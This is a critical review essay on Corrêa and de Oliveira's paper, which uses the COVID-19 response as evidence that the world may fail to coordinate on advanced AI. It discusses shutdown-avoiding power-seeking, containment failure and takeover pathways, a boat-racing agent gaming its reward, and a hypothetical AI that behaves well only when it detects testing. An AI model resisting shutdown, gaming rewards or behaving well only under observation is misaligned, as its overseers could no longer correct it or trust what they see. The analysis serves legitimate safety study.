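# Corrêa and de Oliveira's "Singularity and Coordination Problems": COVID-19 as a lesson for governing AI

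## The paper, its authors and its argument

The Brazilian philosophers Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and Nythamar de Oliveira argue in *Singularity and Coordination Problems: Pandemic Lessons from 2020* (2021) that the world's poor response to COVID-19 is a bad sign for how it will handle advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the paper is an introduction to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. The pandemic comes up only in the last section before the conclusion, but it is important to the argument because the authors present both of their closing lessons as lessons from the pandemic.

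De Oliveira has been professor of ethics and political philosophy at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul (PUCRS), in Porto Alegre, since 1999, according to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. Corrêa was his doctoral student when they wrote the paper. Corrêa came to philosophy from health sciences and electrical engineering, according to his *Curriculum vitae*. He received his doctorate in 2024 with *Dynamic normativity*, a thesis on how to align AI systems with human values.

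Corrêa and de Oliveira posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv on 7 October 2020. Its abstract opened with "Singulitarianism", their name for the strand of transhumanism that studies the possible creation of high-level AI. (Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits.) The *Journal of Futures Studies* accepted the paper on 1 January 2021 and published it that September with a new abstract, which opens with the question whether a Singularity may be on the horizon. In July 2023 the Brazilian journal *Intelligere* reprinted it almost word for word. For the reprint, de Oliveira and Corrêa (2023) reversed the order of their names, updated Corrêa's affiliation and dropped the acknowledgements, but they did not update the argument. They still call the pandemic "current", and the newest system they discuss is still GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI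 released in 2020, although GPT-4 had come out four months before the reprint. In every version, the argument therefore dates from the end of 2020 and covers no more than the first year of the pandemic.

### The terms

Corrêa and de Oliveira start from a common division. Narrow AI is good at specific tasks and cannot carry its skill over to others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that could solve many kinds of problem well across a wide range of domains. As a working definition they take one from a survey of experts by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom: an AGI is a system that exceeds human cognitive ability "in any domain of interest". They call this the more modest option, and it is modest beside the alternative they mention, a machine that could do every possible task, including those at which animals excel. It is still a high bar. If "any" means "every", a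 machine that merely matched people across the board would not reach it. (If "any" means "at least one", a chess program would, which cannot be what they intend.)

Corrêa and de Oliveira use "Singularity" in an unusual way. They apply the word to AI systems that have surpassed human intelligence, and they credit this use to the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. But in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for an event, the runaway change that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought such intelligence might arise in computers, in large networks together with their users, in people very closely linked to machines, or in people whose intellect biologists had improved. In Vinge's sense, there could be a Singularity without any AGI, and no AI system could itself be a Singularity.

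Later writers mostly use the word for an event or process. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the singularity as a sequence in which AI reaches the human level and then develops systems that surpass it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of such predictions, notes that the word has also covered the merger of human biology with machine intelligence. Some sentences in Corrêa and de Oliveira therefore look strange at first, because they use the word for an AI system. They write of a "seed AI", an early system able to improve itself, that becomes a Singularity, and of a Singularity that might take hostile action against humanity. Elsewhere they use it for an event, and in their pages on economic growth a singularity is the point at which a curve goes to infinity. The inconsistency does little harm if one reads "superhuman AI" wherever the Singularity does something, and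 the argument about coordination does not depend on a runaway.

"Takeoff" is the transition to AI far more capable than people. In a fast takeoff, people abruptly find themselves sharing the world with a much more capable entity whose goals they may not know. In a slow takeoff, humanity gradually becomes dependent on advanced AI systems and, "in a way", comes under their control. Corrêa and de Oliveira (2020) had already used this definition in a Portuguese-language paper on how AI might learn human values, submitted in March of that year, so they did not devise it with the pandemic in mind.

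Other writers define a slow takeoff by its pace alone. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Victoria Krakovna quotes this definition in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the essay from which Corrêa and de Oliveira take much of their comparison with COVID-19. Christiano's definition leaves open whether things go well or badly, whereas Corrêa and de Oliveira include a loss of human control in theirs. This difference matters for one of the steps in their argument below.

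Corrêa and de Oliveira define an existential risk as a possible threat "at the extinction level" from present or future technology. The usual definition also includes any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Their argument needs this wider definition, because people might survive a slow takeoff but never regain control. COVID-19 was not an existential risk in either sense, yet they hope that it holds lessons for "other existential threats", which suggests that they count it as one. They would do better not to, because a pandemic can test how governments deal with a common danger without putting the species at risk.

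Strictly, a coordination problem is a situation in which each party does best by matching what the others do, so all of them can get stuck in a bad outcome. Corrêa and de Oliveira use the phrase much more loosely. So does *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), whose cases of "coordination failure" range from overused commons to bank runs.

### The argument in five steps

The paper does not set its argument out formally. Put in order, it goes like this:

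1. AGI is possible, and it may be dangerous.
2. A slow takeoff is much likelier than a fast one.
3. Managing a slow takeoff requires global coordination.
4. In 2020, faced with COVID-19, the world failed to coordinate.
5. So the world may fail again with AI.

Corrêa and de Oliveira devote most of the paper to arguing that AGI is possible and may be dangerous. They draw on theory about goal-seeking agents, surveys of experts, models of economic growth and the abilities of GPT-3. They claim no more than possibility, and they grant that the literature has not reached full consensus even on that.

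Corrêa and de Oliveira argue far less for their claim that a slow takeoff is more likely. When discussing the pandemic, they say they have already argued for it, but in the earlier passage they only call slow takeoffs "a much more realistic possibility" and cite a chapter by the researcher Kaj Sotala. Other parts of the paper are in some tension with this claim. Corrêa and de Oliveira suggest that, once the theory is good enough, a Singularity may be one "Manhattan Project" away, and they describe a model in which an AI becomes superintelligent by improving itself. These ideas are compatible with a slow takeoff but don't make one more likely.

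This gap matters because the comparison with COVID-19 depends on a slow takeoff. If AI grows more capable over years, governments have time to learn from early accidents, act on warnings and agree that there is a problem, and we can ask how well they used the same chances in 2020. Most of those chances would be missing if highly capable AI arrived all at once. We could still learn something from the pandemic about how governments treat a danger that experts have predicted and nobody has yet seen, but much less about how they would manage the takeoff itself.

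In the step about managing a slow takeoff, the authors write, oddly, that global coordination would be required "for a slow takeoff to be avoided". They probably mean "managed", since they have just warned that a slow takeoff is not necessarily easier or less dangerous to manage. But "avoided" also makes sense on their own definition: if a slow takeoff is a gradual slide under the control of machines, one would want to avoid it. To manage a slow takeoff, governments and companies might need to agree on safety measures while they go on building more capable systems. They would have to hold back development everywhere, for as long as the danger lasted, to avoid one altogether. That would be much harder, and a world that could not manage a slow takeoff would certainly be unable to avoid one this way. The argument survives on either reading, but the paper does not make clear what the coordination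 is for.

The warning goes against common opinion. People generally consider a slow takeoff safer than a fast one, according to *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post's author thinks a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, though not safer in every respect. Corrêa and de Oliveira can accept this. They argue, as Krakovna does, that extra time helps only those who use it.

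Corrêa and de Oliveira cite Vinge for their central term, but he was gloomier about coordination than they are. He thought that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage, he argued, that a ban in one place only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He thought people could at most influence the conditions under which it happened. Corrêa and de Oliveira describe the same pressure when they write that while one party invests in AI, another will do so too, but they do not ask whether it makes the coordination they call for impossible. If Vinge was right, the failure they fear has little to do with slow learning or ignored warnings, and governments that had handled COVID-19 perfectly might still have raced to build AGI.

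The authors analyse the failure of 2020 under Krakovna's three headings: the world did not learn from earlier epidemics, did not act efficiently on warnings, and was slow to agree that there was a problem. They then reason from this easier case to the harder one of AI. Epidemiologists fully recognised the risk of a new coronavirus, and the precautions were relatively cheap. If governments did not take them, the authors argue, we can hardly expect a good response to an unfamiliar risk whose very possibility experts dispute. This is the best argument in the paper. It requires only that AI be at least as hard for governments to deal with as a pandemic, not that AI resemble a virus in any detail. It supports only the modest conclusion that the world *may* fail again, because one failure cannot show how likely the next one is.

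### The strong claim and the two lessons

The authors do not always keep to that modest conclusion. At the end of their discussion of the pandemic, they suggest that the world's failure to act together against existential dangers could be "our only and true existential risks". In the same sentence they call the support for this "weak evidence", the label they used a few pages earlier for what GPT-3 shows about the prospects of machine intelligence. In the abstract they drop this caution and write that the pandemic "showed" a lack of coordination to be the world's biggest problem in managing existential risks.

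"Weak evidence" is the right label, but weak evidence doesn't support the claim that a lack of coordination is the "only" risk. The claim does have a sensible basis. Perhaps people could survive any particular danger if they acted together in time, and it would become a catastrophe only if they failed to do so. But Corrêa and de Oliveira themselves list technical problems that nobody had solved, including how to correct or shut down a faulty system that has reasons to resist. Even perfect agreement among governments would not solve that problem. It might give researchers time to solve it, or keep anyone from building the system in the meantime, which is a good reason to want coordination.

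The two closing lessons are milder. The first is that nobody should treat caution as exaggeration and fuss when there is a risk, however small, of existential catastrophe. This hardly involves coordination, since a single government could follow the lesson without consulting any other. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar claim, that discussion of the singularity is justified even for those who think its probability very low. But discussion requires little sacrifice, while caution may mean giving up useful systems or delaying them for years. The lesson is fair as a protest against calling worried researchers fear-mongers, but it is incomplete as a guide to policy because it doesn't specify how much caution a given risk warrants, and "however small" sets no lower limit.

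The second lesson is that a lack of global coordination "may be our biggest enemy after all". This is the strong claim without the "only", and it is much easier to accept, but it leaves nearly all the practical questions open. Early in the paper, Corrêa and de Oliveira list three unanswered questions: which policies would keep the goals of advanced AI in line with human interests, what restrictions to place on its development, and whether anyone can predict when AGI will come. They set out to answer some of these, starting with a long section on forecasts, but they offer little on policies and restrictions beyond the two lessons. The paper proposes no institution, drafts no treaty, and does not say which governments or companies should coordinate with each other. Corrêa and de Oliveira wrote about AI governance in a separate article, *Good AI for the Present of Humanity: Democratizing AI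 Governance* (2021), which they cite here only in a list of research agendas.

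## Theory and forecasts: the case that AGI may come

Corrêa and de Oliveira begin with theory about why AGI might be dangerous, and only then ask whether it is likely to come.

### Why a capable AI might be dangerous

The theory starts from two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made popular. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very capable system could have almost any goal, including a trivial or harmful one. Corrêa and de Oliveira compare this to Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". The comparison is loose, because the thesis is about what a machine would care about, and a machine that could work out what is right might still not care about it. The thesis is also only a claim about what is possible. It undermines the hope that a machine would be good simply because it was clever, but we can't infer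 from it how often developers would end up with a machine whose goals are bad.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for almost any final goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a machine built only to play chess well could therefore be dangerous. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

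Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this second thesis for Markov decision processes. These are simple mathematical worlds in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function gives each state a score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could expect from that state onward, averaged over many possible reward functions, so a state with high power is a good starting point for many different goals.

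Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or keep running and settle permanently in whichever it prefers of two other states. Each of the three final states gets a random score between 0 and 1. Shutting down is worth 1/2 on average, while continuing is worth 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two scores. Each state is equally likely to have the highest score, so continuing is best in two cases out of three. If continuing led to a choice of a thousand final states, it would be best in 1,000 cases out of 1,001.

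The general proof relies on a symmetry rather than on random scores. The larger side's options must include a copy of the smaller side's options. Swapping the scores of matching states then turns any reward function that favours the smaller side into one that favours the larger side. So at most half of the ways to shuffle a given set of scores favour the smaller side.

The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that have the right symmetry, and the result about avoiding shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over the long run. Real AI systems rarely behave optimally, and they usually have only partial information about their surroundings. "Most reward functions" here means most ways of shuffling the scores, whereas developers try to choose a good reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits, though they expect their main conclusions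 to hold more widely. Corrêa and de Oliveira write that most reward functions lead to power-seeking "even in simplified conditions", but the proof works only under such conditions. The theorem is a good answer to critics who think the whole worry comes from imagining machines as people, but it is not a forecast about any existing system.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, set out how such a system might cause a disaster. They used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers draw to show which combinations of failures would cause an accident, for instance in a nuclear power plant. In their scenario, people build a seed AI, which improves itself until it is far more intelligent than they are. It gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all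 hold:

- a superintelligence of this kind is possible;
- somebody builds the seed AI;
- containment fails;
- people fail to give the AI safe goals;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Corrêa and de Oliveira shorten the list of failures to three: confinement fails, value alignment fails, and the AI's goals diverge from ours. The last two are nearly the same, and the shorter list omits deterrence.

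Since all six conditions must hold, preventing any one of them would prevent this kind of catastrophe, which makes the model useful for thinking about where to intervene. It can't be used to estimate how likely the catastrophe is, because small changes in the conditions' probabilities would greatly change the result, and Barrett and Baum don't assign any. If the conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all six holding would be under 2%. At 90% each, it would be 53%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) similarly describes analyses of catastrophic AI risk in general as hard to use directly for setting risk thresholds or choosing between policies.

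Barrett and Baum's model also fits badly with the rest of Corrêa and de Oliveira's argument. Corrêa and de Oliveira think a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one, and they fear that it would lead humanity to gradually lose control of its future. Barrett and Baum allow for a slow takeoff, but they assume for the sake of analysis that losing control is not in itself a catastrophe. In their model, it would be a catastrophe only if the AI went on to do some further great harm.

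### What experts expected, then and now

In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked about 550 people when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", and 170 responded. They defined the term as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The usual summary, "2040 to 2050", covers the medians of the four groups in the survey. The mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, because some people gave very late dates.

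The responses don't seem to have a large bias towards early dates, even though about two thirds came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The 29 respondents from the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave a median of 2050, only ten years later than the AGI enthusiasts' median.

Corrêa and de Oliveira make several mistakes with this survey. They write that a third of respondents classified the development as bad or extremely bad for humanity. Each respondent actually divided 100% probability among five outcomes, and the two bad ones received about 31% on average. The paper's working definition of AGI is also close to one that Müller and Bostrom quote for *superintelligence*, so the 2040 date is for something less capable than AGI as the paper defines it.

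The third mistake is the statement that AI will outperform people within 2 years (10% chance) to 30 years (75% chance). These figures are the median answers to a different question, in which Müller and Bostrom asked how soon superintelligence would follow *once high-level machine intelligence existed*. Müller and Bostrom took the answers to mean that a fast takeoff was improbable. Corrêa and de Oliveira therefore missed support they needed for their claim that a slow takeoff is much likelier.

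For the second survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, questioned 352 researchers who had taken part in two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Corrêa and de Oliveira report that the researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, but thought that automating all human work could take up to 120. It is hard to see why a machine that is better at every task should need another 75 years to do every job, even if employers are slow to adopt it, so the answers probably depended a good deal on how the questions were worded. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, adds that the predictions varied a lot, and that more than half of the researchers did not realise how much they disagreed with each other.

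Forecasts at first changed little in later surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 follow-up in which newly contacted researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The 2016 survey had put that date at 2058, and the paper takes the similarity as a sign of stable opinion.

The most useful recent comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026 from a poll in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for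 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

The experts' median date is ten years later than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but the experts of 2026 were forecasting something considerably harder. Müller and Bostrom had warned that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when one asks. Both medians fit this pattern, which is a good reason not to take the dates too seriously: 2040 was 27 years away in 2013, and 2050 is 24 years away in 2026.

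The heads of AI laboratories expect AGI much sooner. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis knows about models that outsiders have not seen, but he also has a business to promote. But there are signs that the panel underestimated the pace of progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the poll closed in May. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), a forum post that tracks individual forecasters, shows that everyone who changed their forecast between January and April moved it earlier.

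None of this establishes when AGI might arrive, but Corrêa and de Oliveira's argument requires only that informed people take AGI seriously as a possibility, as they already did in 2013.

### Growth that runs to infinity

Their next piece of evidence is a model of economic growth that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. More people have more ideas, ideas improve technology, and better technology lets the same land support more people. If all the gains go into feeding a larger population, the growth *rate* rises with the size of the population. Take a population P that grows at 1% a year when P = 1, at 2% when P = 2, and so on:

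dP/dt = 0.01P²

If P starts at 1, the solution is P = 1/(1 − 0.01t), where t is the number of years. P reaches 2 at year 50, 4 at year 75 and 8 at year 87.5. This growth is hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and P becomes infinite at year 100. With exponential growth at a steady 1%, each doubling would take about 70 years, and P would never become infinite.

A population cannot become infinite, so the pattern had to break at some point, and it did in the twentieth century. The growth rate of the world's population peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. As people became richer and better educated, and fewer of their children died, they had smaller families. The model assumes that extra output leads to extra people, and that stopped being true.

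Corrêa and de Oliveira put the break in the wrong place. They write that it will come with a "maximum population growth rate" in 2100, when there will be between 9.6 and 12.3 billion people. That range comes from "World population stabilization unlikely this century" and is a projection of the population's size, not its growth rate.

They also wrongly describe the hyperbolic growth hypothesis as one of the growth models most accepted by macroeconomists. Kremer's paper is well known as an account of the long period before modern growth, but standard models of modern economies have steady exponential growth, not a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. One of the works they cite in support, Oded Galor's unified growth theory, is meant to explain how economies broke the old link between technology and population.

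The same passage contains a better idea. If machines could come up with ideas in place of people, more output would pay for more machines, which would come up with more ideas, and the loop might start again without any growth in population. Many people who expect explosive growth from AI argue this way. But the argument assumes machines that can replace human researchers, so while it might help us predict what would happen after AGI, it can't be evidence that AGI is coming.

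### A Manhattan Project away

Corrêa and de Oliveira then ask what a determined effort could achieve. The United States spent 0.4% of its GDP on the Manhattan Project and on the Apollo programme, they write, which would now come to about $80 billion a year. Each project actually reached that share only in its most expensive year. They compare this with cheaper scientific successes, such as the Large Hadron Collider, at $475 million a year for ten years. They put the total construction cost of LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, at $33 million. It actually cost hundreds of millions, but that is still tiny beside $80 billion a year. They conclude that, once the theory behind AGI is robust enough, a Singularity may be "a Manhattan Project" away.

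Corrêa and de Oliveira presented $80 billion as an extraordinary national effort, but within five years single companies were spending more. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. In February 2026, Amazon and Alphabet each announced capital spending for the year of more than twice that, much of it for AI. A large part of this money pays for serving customers rather than for research, so it isn't quite the project that Corrêa and de Oliveira imagined.

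Corrêa and de Oliveira were less successful with the condition about theory. Developers trained larger models on more data with more computing power, without waiting for a robust understanding of intelligence. The models improved, although nobody could fully explain how they worked. This would have surprised many AGI researchers too. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) describes a poll of 21 people at an AGI conference in 2009, whose forecasts moved by only a few years when they imagined an extra $100 billion in funding.

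To show that people were already trying to build AGI, Corrêa and de Oliveira cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), which identified 45 projects. They reproduce the list as a table and write that 13 of the projects have active or moderate involvement in safety, two dismiss it and 30 do not specify. But their table lists 14 as involved (11 active and three moderate) and 29 as unspecified. The recount doesn't change their point that most projects had no visible safety work. The table also turns SiMA, a project in Vienna, into "YesA", apparently because somebody replaced the Portuguese *sim* with "yes" throughout.

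The number of AGI projects was never good evidence that AGI was near, because many were tiny. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found 72 active projects, the largest with over 100 times the staff of the smallest. It counted four as large: OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain-research projects based in Lausanne. Anthropic, now one of the leading developers, was founded in 2021, after the survey.

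Corrêa and de Oliveira pass over the findings that matter most for their subject, coordination. Almost all the projects Baum identified were in the United States or allied countries, which he thought could make policy simpler. In the 2020 update, Fitzgerald and her colleagues found American involvement in six of the nine projects with a Chinese lead or partner, and no public sign that any government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. On this evidence, the conditions for cooperation in 2020 were better than Corrêa and de Oliveira's talk of a technology race suggests.

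### From three-digit sums to the Riemann hypothesis

GPT-3's results are the evidence in the paper that has aged best, though Corrêa and de Oliveira were most cautious about them. GPT-3 could answer questions involving three-digit arithmetic, although OpenAI had trained it only to model language. It also scored 81% on a test of everyday physical reasoning without seeing any worked examples. Corrêa and de Oliveira thought that this might be one of the first signs of generalisation in an AI model. But they said there was no evidence that such networks were AGI or a seed AI, and they called GPT-3's results only "weak evidence" that AI research might soon achieve its original aims. Their caution was reasonable in 2020, when GPT-3 was still much worse at arithmetic than a pocket calculator.

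Six years later, AI is solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. It did the planet no harm, but this doesn't refute Minsky, whose machine pursued its one goal without limit. Success in mathematics also isn't AGI, which would have to do equally well in many other kinds of work. But AGI is now much harder to dismiss as science fiction, and general models that grew out of systems like GPT-3 have contributed more to this change than anything in growth theory.

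The same six years are also better evidence for a slow takeoff than anything in the paper. AI became more capable through a long series of public releases, which governments could watch. The remaining progress toward AGI may be faster, since AI now helps to build AI. Corrêa and de Oliveira mention an early case, a 2017 system that designed neural networks, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories.

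## The pandemic as a case: three failures and their parallels in AI

The three failures come from *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, a May 2020 post by Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind. In the post, which she labelled "fairly speculative", she argued that COVID-19 had given the world the same chances to prepare as a slow takeoff would, and that most institutions had wasted them.

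Corrêa and de Oliveira keep all three failures but change the diagnosis. Krakovna blames weak institutions, and doubts that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless better institutions are in place before general AI arrives. Corrêa and de Oliveira write that she raises "three large-scale coordination problems". She says that success would depend on large-scale coordination as well as competent institutions, but a single government could commit or avoid most of the failures she describes. For example, any health ministry can buy masks. Corrêa and de Oliveira also leave out her one hopeful thought, that the upheaval of a slow takeoff might replace institutions that can't adapt with better ones.

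The people who investigated the pandemic found both kinds of fault. In *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response blamed poor strategic choices and inequality as well as an uncoordinated system. In *Achieving vaccination justice* (2021), its co-chairs, Johnson Sirleaf and Clark, traced the failures to a lack of decisive leadership towards cooperation. In *The Lancet Commission on lessons for the future from the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), 28 experts listed ten failures of international cooperation, but also said that too many governments had ignored basic norms of rationality and transparency. Corrêa and de Oliveira's diagnosis is therefore defensible, though they should not have attributed it to Krakovna.

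### Learning from earlier outbreaks

Krakovna's example of a missed lesson is SARS, the coronavirus epidemic of 2002 and 2003. Corrêa and de Oliveira add MERS, another coronavirus, and the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. They report 8,422 SARS cases, 774 deaths and a fatality rate of 11%, but those counts give a rate of 9.2%. They seem to have mixed two sets of figures, though this doesn't affect the argument. Lau, Hsiung and colleagues (2010), in *A comparative epidemiologic analysis of SARS in Hong Kong, Beijing and Taiwan*, give 916 deaths for the same 8,422 cases, which is 11%. The 774 deaths go with the count of 8,096 cases that the Independent Panel uses, which gives 9.6%. The rate also varied a lot between places, from 7% in mainland China to 17% in Canada, according to WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015).

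People with SARS did not pass on the virus until several days after they fell ill, so health workers could contain it by screening and isolating patients. COVID-19 also spread from people without symptoms, so those measures were no longer enough. Corrêa and de Oliveira expect something similar with AI. Society may learn to handle the problems of limited systems and then find that its solutions fail on advanced ones. They give no example, but one might be a system that can tell when its developers are testing it. Developers can find many faults in weaker systems by watching for bad behaviour, but they would miss those of a system that behaved well only during tests, much as screening for symptoms misses carriers who have none.

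In the discussion under Krakovna's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the causes of misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) will probably change little as systems grow more powerful, even if the effects become much worse. If so, people can study the causes in weak systems and fix them before building strong ones.

Whether this works depends on how broadly one describes a problem. Shah's example was an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game for points, and went round in circles collecting turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. The problem has no bearing on AGI if it is described as a fault in one level of one game, but if it is described as "AI systems sometimes do things that are bad for people", solving it would mean solving alignment altogether. The useful lessons must come from a description between these extremes, and Shah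 did not see how to decide which one.

Shah had also thought that governments struggled in 2020 partly because the pandemic brought many new problems, such as broken supply chains. Others in the discussion replied that governments failed at simple tasks that everyone understood. Shah conceded this and agreed that it weakened his first objection. I think it would weaken the objection a good deal if Shah had been arguing only about governments, but he was arguing as much about AI developers, who may know their own systems better than ministers know epidemiology.

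The bigger correction is that some countries did learn from earlier epidemics. The Independent Panel reviewed 28 national responses and found that the Asian countries worst hit by SARS had set up clear chains of command and central health agencies, which they used in 2020. South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam were among the countries that aggressively contained the virus. Countries that had dealt with Ebola also drew on that experience. Scientists had learned from Ebola too. After that epidemic, a new non-profit, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, began to fund early vaccine research, and it was backing COVID-19 vaccines by 20 January 2020, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases.

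Corrêa and de Oliveira's claim that the lessons of past outbreaks did not carry over is therefore too broad. But many of the countries that did learn had suffered badly first, and it would be risky to rely on learning that way with AI.

### Acting on warnings

Corrêa and de Oliveira write that the West had "at least one to three months" to prepare after China raised the alert in December 2019. Krakovna makes the safer claim that it had at least a month. According to the Independent Panel's chronology, the health authorities in Wuhan published a bulletin about 27 cases of pneumonia on 31 December, and WHO alerted all governments on 5 January. Chinese experts confirmed on 20 January that the virus was passing between people. On 30 January, with 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China, WHO declared an international emergency, its highest level of alert. Many governments still waited until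 March to act, and the Panel calls February "a lost month". By 11 March, when WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, there were 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

Corrêa and de Oliveira also criticize governments for not stocking masks, medical supplies or testing kits. This is broadly right, though some had built up stocks after the 2009 influenza pandemic and then let them run down. By March 2020, global demand for protective equipment exceeded manufacturing capacity by an estimated 40%, and by April, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies. The precautions would have been cheap. In 2016 an expert commission proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness, against possible pandemic losses of over $6 trillion during the century.

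The depleted stocks are a more useful example for AI than stocks that never existed. A frightening accident might well persuade governments to adopt safety measures, but they would have to keep paying for them through years without one.

Shah's second objection was that most institutions acted within about two months in 2020, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for a slow takeoff lasting years. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the discussion, went further and argued that the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly and changed everything within weeks.

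Krakovna partly agreed. She had first drafted the essay as a comparison with a "medium" takeoff, one that takes months, and she said she was not very confident in the analogy overall. Unlike Corrêa and de Oliveira, she distinguished the response after January 2020, which she considered most relevant to a medium takeoff, from readiness before 2020, which she considered the better guide to a slow one.

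This is a good reply, and the Independent Panel's evidence supports it. Between the 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions published 16 reports recommending improvements. Governments never carried out most of them, despite clear advice and several smaller outbreaks. Shah is right that a slow takeoff would give governments more time than they had in early 2020, but they made poor use of the decade before that.

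His third objection was that AI safety researchers hope to prevent dangerous systems, not react quickly after they exist. People can decide not to build or release an AI system, whereas they cannot rule out new diseases. Krakovna answered that people can also make pandemics less likely by reducing contact with wild animals and preventing laboratory leaks. Shah agreed, but thought it unclear whether the world had done especially badly at this before COVID-19. The origin of the virus is still disputed, so the pandemic is poor evidence either way. A government that holds back a useful AI system also gives up much more than the cost of some masks, and the Independent Panel found that "wait and see" already looked like the cheaper choice in February 2020.

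Krakovna said later that she believed governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron, a variant that appeared in late 2021, than to the original virus. She took this as a sign that institutions can get better at heeding warnings with practice, which accidents with narrow AI might also provide. But she had this hope only for warnings that resemble earlier ones. Some of the fast reactions were also useless, such as the travel bans that Canada and Britain imposed when Omicron was already spreading at home.

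### Agreeing that there is a problem

Corrêa and de Oliveira write that some leaders dismissed COVID-19 as "just a little flu". They name nobody, but Brazilian readers would recognise the phrase as *gripezinha*, the word their president, Jair Bolsonaro, used in March 2020. Corrêa and de Oliveira see the same attitude to AI, where people regard sceptics as prudent and advocates of precaution as fear-mongers.

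Krakovna makes the same comparison but draws a different lesson. Responding to COVID-19 in time meant acting before there was a consensus, at the risk of seeming to overreact, and she expects the same to be true of AI. Corrêa and de Oliveira treat consensus as the first step and look for the obstacles to it. The events of 2020 support Krakovna's view. WHO's emergency committee was split when it met on 22 and 23 January, and it did not recommend declaring an international emergency until a week later. The Independent Panel thought that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a declaration by the first meeting, and that WHO could have told countries to assume the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise.

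Corrêa and de Oliveira argue that the main obstacle to consensus on AI is that what counts as "artificial intelligence" keeps changing. In their view, we call an act intelligent when we don't fully understand how somebody does it. A person who can multiply huge numbers in their head seems like a prodigy until they explain the trick, and then the feat looks like mere arithmetic. Similarly, people thought chess required intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Corrêa and de Oliveira say the same happened with Go, Atari games, language and engineering design. They conclude that if people always discount what machines can do, nobody will take the possibility of unsafe AI seriously.

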